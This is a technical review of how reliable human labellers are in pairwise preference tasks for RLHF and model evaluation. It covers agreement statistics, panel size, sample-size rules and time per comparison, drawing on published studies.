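# Reliability of human labellers in pairwise preference tasks: time limits, certainty thresholds and agreement among a small panel

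## How human comparisons become training data

In pairwise preference labelling, a person, the labeller, sees two AI-generated answers to the same request and records which is better. Developers use these comparisons to check whether a new model improves on an old one, and to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn a high score under a formula that an engineer wrote. RLHF bases the score on human judgements instead, because nobody can write a formula for a good summary or a helpful reply.

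Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the method to two research groups that independently proposed learning from preferences in 2011. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled it up to deep neural networks that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to the language model GPT-2. Human comparisons are still used, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 says the company engages workers for "preference selection". AI models now supply some preference labels too, and Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,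 a textbook on the method, that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown.

### From a choice to a score

The model in training is called the policy. Suppose it has to summarise a post from the website Reddit. It generates two summaries, A and B, which differ because each involves some random sampling. A labeller reads the post and both summaries, and picks A. (Ziegler and colleagues in fact showed four summaries at a time, to get more out of each reading of the post.)

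People cannot supply such answers fast enough to steer the policy directly. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, the policy went through two million rounds of practice, but the researchers had at most 60,000 human labels. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to stand in for the labellers by giving any output a score that predicts what they would choose. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that this split also lets developers test the reward model by itself before any policy learns from it.

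The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952. Write s(A) and s(B) for the two scores. The chance that a labeller prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B)))).

Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every output's score doesn't change the prediction. If A scores 1 point more than B, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or a 73% chance that the labeller picks A. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues note that chess ratings work similarly, with the difference between two players' Elo ratings giving the odds that one beats the other.

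Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

loss = −[y · log P + (1 − y) · log(1 − P)],

where P is the predicted chance of A, and y is 1 if the labeller chose A and 0 if the labeller chose B. With a prediction of 73%, a choice of A costs 0.31 and a choice of B costs 1.31. The surprising answer also pushes the scores harder: the slope of the loss with respect to the score difference is P − y, which is 0.73 in size after a choice of B and 0.27 after a choice of A.

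The size of the score gap depends on how often labellers disagree. If 73 of 100 labellers choose output A, the loss for that pair is lowest when the gap is log(73/27), or about 0.99. If they split evenly, the best gap is 0. Training treats disagreement as a sign that the two outputs are close in quality, whatever caused it.

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun and Shen (2024) argue that the exact formula does not matter, because a reward model only has to put outputs in the right order and ordinary classifiers can do this as well. The right order is enough for a developer who generates several outputs and keeps the one with the top score, but the next step of the pipeline also depends on the size of the gaps between scores.

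### From scores to a new policy

The policy now practises on new posts, and reinforcement learning shifts it towards summaries that score well. Left unchecked, it can drift into gibberish that happens to score highly, so Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty for straying from the original model:

R(A) = s(A) − β · log(π(A) / ρ(A)).

Here π(A) is the probability that the new policy would write summary A, ρ(A) is the probability under the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal policy under this objective gives each output a probability proportional to ρ(A) · exp(s(A) / β). With β = 0.1, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for news articles, a half-point advantage in score multiplies a summary's odds against its rival by exp(5), about 148. Real training does not reach that ideal, but a small difference in score can still change the policy's behaviour substantially.

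After training, people compare the new model with an old one. For a task that asked for vivid description, Ziegler and colleagues had both models continue 1,024 passages from books. A model won a comparison when at least two of three labellers preferred its continuation. The new model, trained on 5,000 comparisons, won 86% of the time.

Developers often repeat the process with outputs from the improved policy, because a reward model is unreliable on outputs unlike those it was trained on. For example, when Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training on the video game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

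### Why comparisons and not marks out of ten

Ziegler and colleagues at first asked labellers for marks out of ten, which could carry more information than a bare choice. Two good labellers would often use the scale differently, so the researchers had to normalise everyone's marks. Many marks bunched at 7 and 8, which let a careless worker pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. The marks also drifted during training because labellers adjusted their idea of a typical output as the policy's outputs changed. Christiano and colleagues likewise found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores.

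Those were researchers' impressions from their own projects. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) later tested the question directly in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. They recruited 15 experts in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, and had them judge the same 150 paintings by both comparison and rating. On Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, the experts reached 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings from 1 to 5. Agreement was higher with comparisons in 14 of 15 combinations of genre and criterion. The experts made far more comparisons (45,900) than ratings (3,750), but agreement was still higher with comparisons when the researchers equalised the number of judgements. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) similarly found that annotators agreed more when they saw two translations side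 by side, although their agreement was still only fair.

Comparisons have no fixed scale, so an expert can rank fifty paintings without revealing whether the best of them is any good. Zhao and colleagues needed ratings to set the scale, and used paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as reference points for the rest. Language model data has the same limitation. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternative shown.

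### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated judgements, by one person or several, give the same answer. Validity is the degree to which they measure the quality they are meant to measure, and good reliability does not guarantee it.

Averaging over labellers reduces independent errors but not shared ones, so high agreement does not show that the labels are correct. Suppose one answer to a question about a medicine is warm and neatly laid out but gives the wrong dose, while another is plain and correct. If three labellers who do not look up the dose all choose the warm answer, and choose it again a week later, their labels are perfectly reliable but wrong. Adding a hundred labellers with the same habit would only make the wrong answer look more certain. By contrast, labellers who guess blindly half the time and judge correctly the other half often contradict one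 another, yet each is right 75% of the time, and a majority of three is right 84% of the time if their errors are independent.

In a 2019 study by Ziegler and colleagues, labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to ones written by people for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the model was mostly copying. It lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. The labellers' preference was partly justified, because copying kept the summaries truthful and the instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying. However, they also preferred the first three sentences of the text to the human summary, 97% of the time on Reddit posts. The researchers concluded that labellers were judging something other than the quality the researchers had in mind, and suspected that some were mainly checking for copying because it is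 quick.

Individual answers in that project were not very consistent. On Reddit summaries, two labellers picked the same option out of four 46% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, while a labeller and a researcher agreed only 38% of the time. The margins of error are wide, so the gap between 46% and 38% is only suggestive, but it is what we would expect if labellers shared a standard that differed from the researchers'.

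### Three sources of disagreement

When two labellers disagree about whether output A or output B is better, one of them may have made a mistake, the outputs may be nearly equal in quality, or the two people may want different things.

Labellers sometimes misread an output, lose attention or press the wrong key, even when one output is far better. The plain Bradley-Terry formula does not allow for such slips, because at a large enough score difference it gives a contrary answer almost no probability. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random. This caps the predicted probability that the labeller prefers the higher-scoring output at 95%, and lowers it from 73% to 71% when the score difference is 1.

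Nearly equal pairs are common because both outputs usually come from the same policy. Ziegler and colleagues observed that such pairs have no clear right answer, and that even careful people with a shared understanding of the task disagree about them. When the researchers labelled examples themselves, choosing from four options, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time. Often every summary had some flaw, and the labeller had to decide whether an omission was worse than a clumsy sentence. The Bradley-Terry model describes this kind of disagreement well.

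More care will not remove disagreements that come from differences in what people want. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, which better instructions or corrected mistakes can reduce, from signal, which reflects the labellers' own beliefs and experience. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for signal in two large datasets of chatbot answers. They found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. In the samples they read closely, labellers often split over length, with some wanting detail and others a short reply. Other splits came from vague requests, where each answer addressed a different reading of the request. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% of the sampled cases from one dataset and 24% from the other.

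Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than labelling mistakes, but the evidence supports a narrower claim. They had already removed many close calls by dropping pairs on which every labeller reported a tie or a slight preference. Assigning causes to the disagreements also took judgement, and the researchers agreed only moderately with one another. Still, taste plainly accounts for much of the disagreement that a reward model would otherwise treat as closeness in quality.

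The choices alone cannot settle which source is at work. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved this for the standard arrangement, in which labellers are anonymous and must pick a side. An even split fits three quite different situations:

| What lies behind a 50/50 split | Two different labellers disagree | One labeller contradicts their own earlier answer | Labellers decline to choose, if allowed |
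|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers from moment to moment | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always want A, half always want B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone thinks neither is better | 50% | 50% | 100% |

One-off forced choices cannot distinguish these rows, however many are collected. Asking the same person twice reveals lasting disagreement between people, and letting people decline to choose reveals hidden ties. Saravanan and colleagues give an exact rule for repeated answers. A choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and τ is the variance across people of each person's average answer. The rate at which different people disagree, minus the rate at which one person disagrees with themselves, equals τ/2. In the middle row, τ is 1 and the difference is 50 percentage points.

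The proof assumes that a labeller's second answer does not depend on the first, so a person who remembers the pair and repeats the old answer will seem to have a more settled preference than they do. Lasting disagreement between labellers also does not have to come from a difference in values, since someone who has misunderstood the instructions will consistently disagree with everyone else too.

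### Four choices in setting up the work

Anyone organising this kind of labelling has to decide how long each comparison should take. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds on average, but they were watching video clips one or two seconds long, so that figure isn't a reliable guide for comparing pages of text.

The organiser also has to decide how certain a labeller must be before answering. Christiano and colleagues offered a "tie" button and a "can't tell" button, and asked labellers to use "can't tell" sparingly.

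Researchers also choose who is on the panel and how many of them judge each pair. Ziegler and colleagues used three labellers per item to evaluate their models, but during training they sent only 5% of questions to several people, mainly to measure agreement.

The last decision is whether the people who supplied the training labels should also judge the finished model. Ziegler and colleagues used the same contractor, Scale AI, for both labelling and evaluation, and called the practice "perilous". A good result shows that the model has learned to please those labellers, and if they reward copied sentences, a model that copies sentences will be rated well.

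## How agreement among a small panel is measured and what it shows

The simplest measure of reliability is the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two labellers choose the same output. If they judge 100 pairs of summaries and pick the same summary 73 times, their agreement rate is 73%. But two people flipping coins would agree about half the time, so statisticians have several ways to correct for chance agreement.

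### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa makes this correction for two labellers:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe).

Here Po is the observed agreement rate and Pe is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when the labellers always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often. With two options and Pe at 50%, an agreement rate of 73% gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.46.

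Chance agreement depends on how often each labeller gives each answer. If a developer shuffles which output appears on the left, each labeller should pick the left-hand one about half the time, so 50% is a fair assumption. If both labellers instead favoured the same answer and each gave it 90% of the time, chance agreement would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. An agreement rate of 85% would then give a kappa of only 0.17.

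A low kappa is hard to interpret without the raw agreement rate. In an extreme case from *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how AI models use remembered preferences, two annotators checked whether 200 pairs of test items were properly matched. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was 0. This happens when one annotator gives the same answer all 200 times and the other gives a different answer once. On another question, where both answers were common, the two agreed 99.25% of the time and kappa was 0.985.

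Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more labellers. For each item, it uses the share of labeller pairs that agree. If three people split two to one, one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the item scores 1/3. The average of these shares replaces Po, and Pe is calculated from how often the panel as a whole gave each answer. Every item must have the same number of labels.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

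α = 1 − Do / De,

where Do is the observed disagreement and De the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can handle missing labels, which is useful when nobody on the panel judges everything. It can also count some disagreements as worse than others, so that "A" against "tie" weighs less than "A" against "B". James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these statistics, describes alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two people label every item. The two are close but not identical, because alpha pools both people's answers to estimate chance.

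For ratings on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the items:

ICC = V(items) / (V(items) + V(raters) + V(error)).

V(raters) is the variation due to some people marking more strictly than others, and V(error) is the remaining variation. An ICC of 0.25 means that a quarter of the variation in single ratings comes from differences between the items. This version, written ICC(2,1), treats the raters as a sample from a larger population.

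These figures are all estimates, and James recommends publishing a confidence interval with each. With 200 shared pairs, an agreement rate of 73% has a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so kappa could plausibly be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.58. With 50 pairs, the margin of error for agreement doubles to about 12 points.

### Why the number of options matters

Three people guessing at random will all agree 25% of the time if they have two options, but only 6.25% of the time if they have four. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of language models' social intelligence, three annotators chose from four answers and all agreed on 39.18% of items. That is more than six times the chance rate, but it would be a modest result with two options. The published breakdown implies that any two annotators agreed about 57% of the time. Correcting for the 25% rate at which two annotators would agree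 by chance gives 0.42, the same as 71% agreement on two options.

The same correction nearly eliminates a 13-point gap in agreement between two of OpenAI's early studies. In Ziegler and colleagues' study, researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time when they chose the best of four outputs. A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reported 73% agreement between researchers who chose from two. The corrected figures are 0.47 and 0.46. They are not fully comparable, however, because two people who disagree about the best of four summaries may still agree on most of the pairwise comparisons among them.

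### What agreement implies about accuracy

Suppose that every pair has a better output, and that each labeller finds it with probability p, independently of everyone else. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2.

If labellers are equally accurate and make errors independently, an agreement rate of 73% means each is right with probability p = (1 + √0.46) / 2, or about 0.84. A majority of three such labellers is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 93%.

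| Agreement rate | Kappa, if chance is 50% | Implied accuracy of one labeller | Implied accuracy of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 72% | 81% |
| 73% | 0.46 | 84% | 93% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 89% | 96% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 95% | 99% |

The equation has a second solution, which for 73% agreement is p = 0.16. Two people who usually choose the worse output can agree as often as two who usually choose the better one, so ruling out this solution requires evidence from outside the labels.

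The calculation fails when labellers make the same errors. Suppose that both labellers choose the longer but worse answer on a fifth of the pairs, and that they err independently on the rest. If each is right on 79% of the remaining pairs, they agree on 73% of all pairs, but each is right on only 63%.

If the two labellers' errors are not assumed to be independent, an agreement rate of 73% is compatible with an average accuracy anywhere from 13.5% to 86.5%. This is because exactly one labeller is right whenever they disagree, but they could be both right or both wrong every time they agree. The 84% from the independence formula is close to the top of this range.

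Differences in difficulty between pairs also lower the accuracy estimate. Suppose that 46% of the pairs are obvious to everyone, and labellers can only guess on the other 54%. Agreement is again 73% (46% plus half of 54%), but accuracy is also 73%. A majority vote of three labellers would not raise it, because all three would be guessing on the hard pairs. If errors are independent on each pair and nobody does worse than chance on any of them, accuracy could be anywhere from 73% to 84% when agreement is 73%.

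### Stiennon and colleagues' panel

Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and wanted to avoid the mismatch between labellers and researchers that Ziegler's team had encountered. New labellers worked through a shared set of examples. For some of these, the team immediately showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept labellers who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. It also answered questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest performers.

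On pairs of summaries from one early model, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Both figures exclude pairs on which either person was indifferent. The standard errors were 2 and 4 percentage points, so the gap is too small to show that the labellers matched the researchers better than the researchers matched one another. The 77% agreement shows that people can learn a research team's standard, at least when the team selects and coaches them for it. Agreement rates do not measure validity, which is whether the standard is a good one.

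Agreement depended heavily on which summaries were compared. Researchers agreed about 80% of the time when one summary came from a basic model and the other from a person, but only about 65% when both came from the same trained policy. Developers who keep collecting comparisons as a policy improves will see many of these harder pairs.

After the researchers discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test set for reward models that score long research reports, shows a similar rise. Annotators' rankings agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion, and the team discarded the items that remained in dispute. Discussion may bring out a fact that one person missed, which improves the labels, or the less confident person may give way. In either case the final answers are no longer independent, so putting 95% into the formula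 above would not show that each researcher was right 97% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues also found that, on training pairs with enough labels, a single labeller agreed with researchers 72% of the time and the most common answer among three labellers agreed 77% of the time.

The independence formula predicts a slightly larger gain. Agreement of 72% implies that each person is right 83% of the time and that a majority of three is right 92% of the time. A researcher who is also right 83% of the time would agree with this majority on about 78% of the pairs (0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17). Starting from 73% agreement instead gives 79%.

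The shortfall is only one or two points, well within the uncertainty. A clear shortfall would have suggested that labellers were repeating one another's mistakes, or that many pairs were too close for extra votes to settle. The gain from voting is more informative, because there would have been none if all the disagreement had come from pairs on which people could only guess. Some of the disagreement was therefore probably independent error.

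Yet the vote does not show that the labels were right. Suppose that labellers and researchers all chose the same wrong summary on a fifth of the pairs and made independent errors on the rest. A vote of three would then raise agreement from 72% to 76%, though each person would be right on only 62% of pairs. The observed 77% lies between this prediction and the 78% expected if all errors were independent, so we cannot tell from it whether individual labellers are right on 83% of pairs or 62%.

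Agreement rates between 70% and 80% are still common. In Ma, Xia and colleagues' *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), three annotators judged 500 pairs of AI-generated music a second time. They matched the original labels on 75.2% of pairs for musicality and 75.0% for how well the music followed the instructions.

### How much a larger panel helps

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k ratings from the reliability R of a single one:

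R(k) = k × R / (1 + (k − 1) × R).

The reliability of a panel's average rating follows from the definition of the ICC, because averaging over k people divides V(raters) and V(error) by k and leaves V(items) unchanged. The first few extra raters help most. If a single rater's reliability R is 0.25, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.50, the average of nine has 0.75, and the average of 27 has 0.90.

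In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) measured these quantities for chatbot replies. They took 100 prompts from real conversations, each with two replies, and had 94 people score replies from 1 to 100. One group read the replies and the other heard them in a synthetic voice. Each reply received about nine ratings in each format.

The reliability of a single rating was 0.241 for text and 0.312 for audio, both poor by the usual conventions. Three to four raters gave moderate reliability (at least 0.50). The full panels of about nine raters reached 0.738 for text, just below the 0.75 threshold for good reliability, and 0.806 for audio, which is above it.

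The Spearman-Brown formula reproduces these panel figures almost exactly. It gives 0.739 for an R of 0.241 with 8.9 raters, and 0.807 for an R of 0.312 with 9.2 raters. This match is not independent evidence for the formula, because the researchers calculated the single-rater and panel figures from the same variance estimates, and Spearman-Brown is the algebra that connects the two. Testing the formula would require drawing separate panels of different sizes from the raw ratings and checking how closely their averages matched.

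The formula also assumes that each new rater is as good as the existing ones. In a follow-up, Broukhim and colleagues played the earlier part of the conversation aloud to a new group, and single-rater reliability fell to 0.032. They traced the drop to raters who barely distinguished between the replies. At that reliability, a panel would need about 30 raters to reach moderate reliability.

Moreover, these figures describe ratings, while a comparison depends only on the difference between two replies to the same prompt. If one prompt drew two good replies and another drew two bad ones, the gap in quality between the prompts' replies raises the ICC without helping anyone choose within a pair. This may partly explain why the text and audio panels, each fairly reliable by itself, chose the same winner on only 53 of the 100 prompts.

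The participants also recorded a direct choice between the two replies. Krippendorff's alpha for these choices was close to zero, at 0.03 for text and 0.01 for audio. Broukhim and colleagues attribute this to the shuffled order of the replies, since two people who preferred the same reply but saw it in different positions would record opposite letters. Converting each answer from a position to the output it refers to before measuring agreement on shuffled pairs would avoid this problem.

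### How many judgements it takes to separate two models

Even perfectly careful labellers will not show which of two similar models people prefer if there are too few comparisons. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule for the number required. Let δ be the margin by which the better model's win rate exceeds 50%. For a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of judgements is about

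n = 2.63 / δ².

Ties do not count towards n. A 70–30 split takes about 66 judgements, a 60–40 split about 263 and a 55–45 split about 1,050, so halving the margin quadruples the number of judgements needed.

Many differences between models are large enough to detect with few judgements. Lee examined 34 pairs of models with at least 200 judgements each on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The median pair would have needed only 26 judgements. But six of the 34 had a margin of 10 points or less, and detecting the median margin among those six would take 506 judgements. An inconclusive result from 200 judgements is therefore poor evidence that two models are equally good.

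Lee suggests estimating the margin with a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements. In one worked example, a model wins 56% of 50 pilot judgements, which implies that about 731 are needed. The pilot is too small to support such a precise figure. Its standard error is 7 points, so the true margin could easily be zero or twice as large as it appears. If it were twice as large, about 180 judgements would be enough.

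The rule also assumes that judgements are independent, which is less likely to hold for a small panel. If every pair of judgements had a correlation of 0.001, no number of them would be worth more than 1,000 independent ones, which is too few under the rule to detect a 55–45 split. Lee found almost no correlation among Arena judgements on the same prompt, but this is weak evidence about a panel of five, where each member contributes a fifth of the data and may have consistent personal preferences.

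For example, suppose that people differ in how often they prefer a new model, with a standard deviation of 10 points around an average of 55%. A five-person panel's estimate of that average will have a standard error of at least 10 / √5, or about 4.5 points, however many pairs the panel judges. That is nearly as large as the new model's 5-point lead over 50%. Meeting Lee's standard would take about 42 labellers, each with unlimited time.

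Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured a related effect by resampling real toxicity ratings of social media comments, which people had rated in batches of 20. They looked for the number of ratings needed to detect a deliberately worsened model. Detecting a difference in accuracy took 500 ratings when they ignored which ratings came from the same batch of people, and 2,500 when they kept the batches together. These were ratings rather than comparisons, but the statistical problem is the same. An analysis that treats 1,000 labels from five people as 1,000 separate opinions will overstate the certainty of its results.

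### Whether other people would agree

High agreement within a panel does not show whether a different panel would give the same answers. Confidence intervals often don't account for this either. Broukhim and colleagues, for instance, calculated theirs by resampling the replies, so the intervals reflect variation in the replies but not in who was on the panel.

Experts can also have difficulty agreeing. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to fictional users with mental health problems. After practising with the rating scales together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy and potential harm. The single-rater ICC ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and the average of all three raters had a pooled reliability of only 0.525.

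The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether a reply was clear about the limits of AI. One of them gave 92% of the replies a 2 on this factor. Of the 170 replies that a second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave 163 a 2. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, which means they disagreed more than chance would predict. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said a reply earned a high mark only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

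Jafari and colleagues conclude that such disagreement is irreducible, and that averaging produces a compromise that matches no expert's judgement. They have strong evidence that the differences are lasting, because the same three people rated every reply and their ratings fit the reasons they gave. But a study with three raters and one practice session cannot establish that the disagreement is irreducible. A written rule that replies must disclose that they come from an AI would probably settle much of the dispute about boundaries, although whoever wrote it would be choosing one psychiatrist's standard over another's.

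The low figures also would not carry over directly to pairwise comparisons. A psychiatrist who scores every reply one point lower than a colleague does reduces the ICC, but the two may still prefer the same reply in every pair. Comparisons remove constant differences in strictness, but people who want different things from a reply may still disagree.

Zhang and colleagues, who trace most disagreement to such differences in taste, treat it as information rather than noise. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was only 0.268 and 0.389 in their two datasets. On this view, a low kappa may accurately reflect a divided public. Reward models trained in the standard way lost that information, favouring one answer about as strongly when people were split as when they agreed. A reward model that predicted a spread of scores for each answer was better at identifying the split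 cases.

A forced choice can also hide that people find both answers acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three replies to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. They give the date of Malaysia's independence as a question with more than one defensible answer, because the Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957 and Malaysia was formed in 1963. On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two replies had majority support, so a system that kept only the winner would discard at least one other majority-supported reply.

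That 79% is weaker evidence of competing cultural viewpoints than it appears. Participants accepted 65% of all replies, and if they had accepted each one independently with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved replies. The result shows that people often accept several answers. The written explanations that Chua and colleagues collected are better evidence that the reasons were sometimes cultural or local.

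A different panel can change many individual labels without changing how the models rank. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) studied MultiPref, one of Zhang and colleagues' two datasets. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair of answers in it. On the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the two groups gave different labels 23.6% of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Both groups still ranked the six models in the same order.

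Some of those reversals would occur even if experts and crowdworkers did not differ. If all four people were independently right 84% of the time and there were no ties, two unanimous pairs would still choose opposite winners about 7% of the time. The 9.2% is therefore not enough on its own to conclude that the groups have different standards.

The ranking's stability is also partly luck. Switching from one group to the other typically moved a model's win rate by about 2 points, and two of the models were only 0.8 points apart. Jha estimates an 86% chance that a change of panel would alter the order on a leaderboard of ten models covering the same range.

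### One label on many pairs, or several on fewer

A developer with a fixed budget can buy one label for each of 3,000 pairs or three labels for each of 1,000, and the better choice depends on what the labels are for.

If the aim is to estimate how often people prefer one model to another, it is best to spread the labels out. With B labels in total and k on each pair, the variance of the estimated win rate is

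(k × Vb + Vw) / B.

Vb is the variance between pairs in the share of people who prefer the new model, and Vw is the variance between people who judge the same pair. The result is smallest when k is 1. Suppose the share of people who prefer the new model averages 55% and varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 30 points. One label on each of 3,000 pairs gives a standard error of 0.9 points, and three labels on each of 1,000 pairs give 1.2 points. This calculation leaves out the error from using the same few people throughout, which adding pairs does not reduce.

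Labelling each pair several times is more valuable when every label has to be right, as in a test set for reward models. Under the independence assumption, 73% agreement implies that single labels are right 84% of the time and majority votes of three 93% of the time. With 3,000 labels, the developer has to choose between 3,000 pairs with about 480 wrong labels and 1,000 pairs with about 70. Stiennon and colleagues found in their own test that voting made labels more reliable, but they usually collected one label per pair to cover more pairs.

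Research on other kinds of labelling is mixed on whether it helps more to label more items or to collect more labels per item. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) reports simulations on emotion-label datasets in which spreading a fixed budget over more items worked better than concentrating it on fewer at all 15 budget levels tested. Extra labels on the same item still helped, but by less each time. On one dataset of emotional speech, the first additional vote reduced the prediction error by 0.583 and the second by 0.221. By contrast, Pandita and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which adding raters per item improved reliability more than adding items did, and one of these studies recommends more than ten raters per item.

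Much of this conflict comes from differences in what the researchers wanted to measure. A single rating per item can be enough to find the most common answer, as it was for the toxicity comments in Pandita and colleagues' experiments. Measuring how opinion divides on each item requires many raters per item. For a set of chatbot conversations, the measures that compared the full spread of opinion worked best with 40 to 100 raters per item. Even simple accuracy needed 40 there, but that dataset has only 350 conversations to spread the ratings across.

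A developer can also use more labellers on some pairs than on others. Stiennon and colleagues drew 10–20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool, which let them monitor agreement while most pairs received one label. Broukhim and colleagues propose using AI ratings to decide where extra people are needed. When an AI model scored two replies very differently, a single human rating matched the full panel's winner on 76–78% of prompts. When the AI scores were close, it matched on 49–52%. They estimate that using three raters on prompts with close scores and two on the others would cut the cost of rating the others by about a third.

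Whichever design a developer chooses, the published data should record who gave each label. Jha tried to compare groups of labellers in four datasets but had to abandon two. In one, no two people had judged the same item, and the other contained only combined scores with no record of who gave them.

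## How long labellers spend on a comparison

A comparison can take a few seconds or several minutes, depending largely on how much the labeller has to watch, read or hear. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues collected useful labels every few seconds, but they designed the task so that nearly everything a labeller needed was on the screen.

### Labels in seconds

Their contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of video clips. The clips lasted 1.5 seconds for simulated robots and 1.7 seconds for Atari games. Contractors pressed the left or right arrow key to choose the better clip, up for a tie and down for "can't tell". They took three to five seconds per answer, so each experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

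Contractors applied rules that the researchers had already worked out, which is probably quicker than forming an opinion from scratch. For a hopping robot, for instance, the instructions were to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to use its height as a tiebreaker. Contractors also prepared for labelling an Atari game by playing it for five minutes, because short clips often don't reveal what a game is about.

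The researchers also told contractors to judge only events they could see in the clip and to ignore how many lives the player had left or which level it had reached. If the player was already dead when the clip began, contractors treated the clip as average play. These instructions meant contractors never had to reconstruct what had happened earlier or predict what would happen next. They also suited the reward model, which scored each moment of play from a few frames and added up the scores over the clip. The model could not have learned much from a label that depended on something outside the clip.

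The researchers aimed for the shortest clips in the range where evaluation time rose roughly in proportion to clip length. Below that range, people still needed a while to understand the situation, so shortening the clips further saved little time. Longer clips taught the reward model more per comparison but less per frame, so very long clips would have wasted labellers' time.

On Qbert, the program trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level, although one trained on labels computed from the game's score did well. Christiano and colleagues suggested that short clips of Qbert may be confusing and hard to evaluate. That fits their observation that longer clips were often easier to compare in Atari games because they gave more context.

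### Reading and listening

A labeller who compares two pieces of writing has to read both and may also need to check facts that appear in neither. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds, or about seven minutes, to choose between two long answers to a deliberately difficult query. When they also marked the passages they liked and disliked, they took 455 seconds, only 36 seconds longer, probably because careful reading took up most of the time in both cases.

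Some comparisons of long documents are much quicker. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers to judge AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks. The researchers had instructed the AI model to write excellent, good and intermediate answers. The lawyers compared answers in pairs on some tasks, and on others they scored each answer against a list of criteria worth points (a rubric). The median time was 1.92 minutes for a comparison and 4.73 minutes for scoring an answer with a rubric.

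Comparisons also recovered the intended order of quality better than rubric scores did. Labellers chose the answer meant to be better in 66.9% of individual comparisons, while rubric scores put the two answers in the intended order 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half. When the researchers combined all the judgements on each task, the average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores, where 1 is a perfect match.

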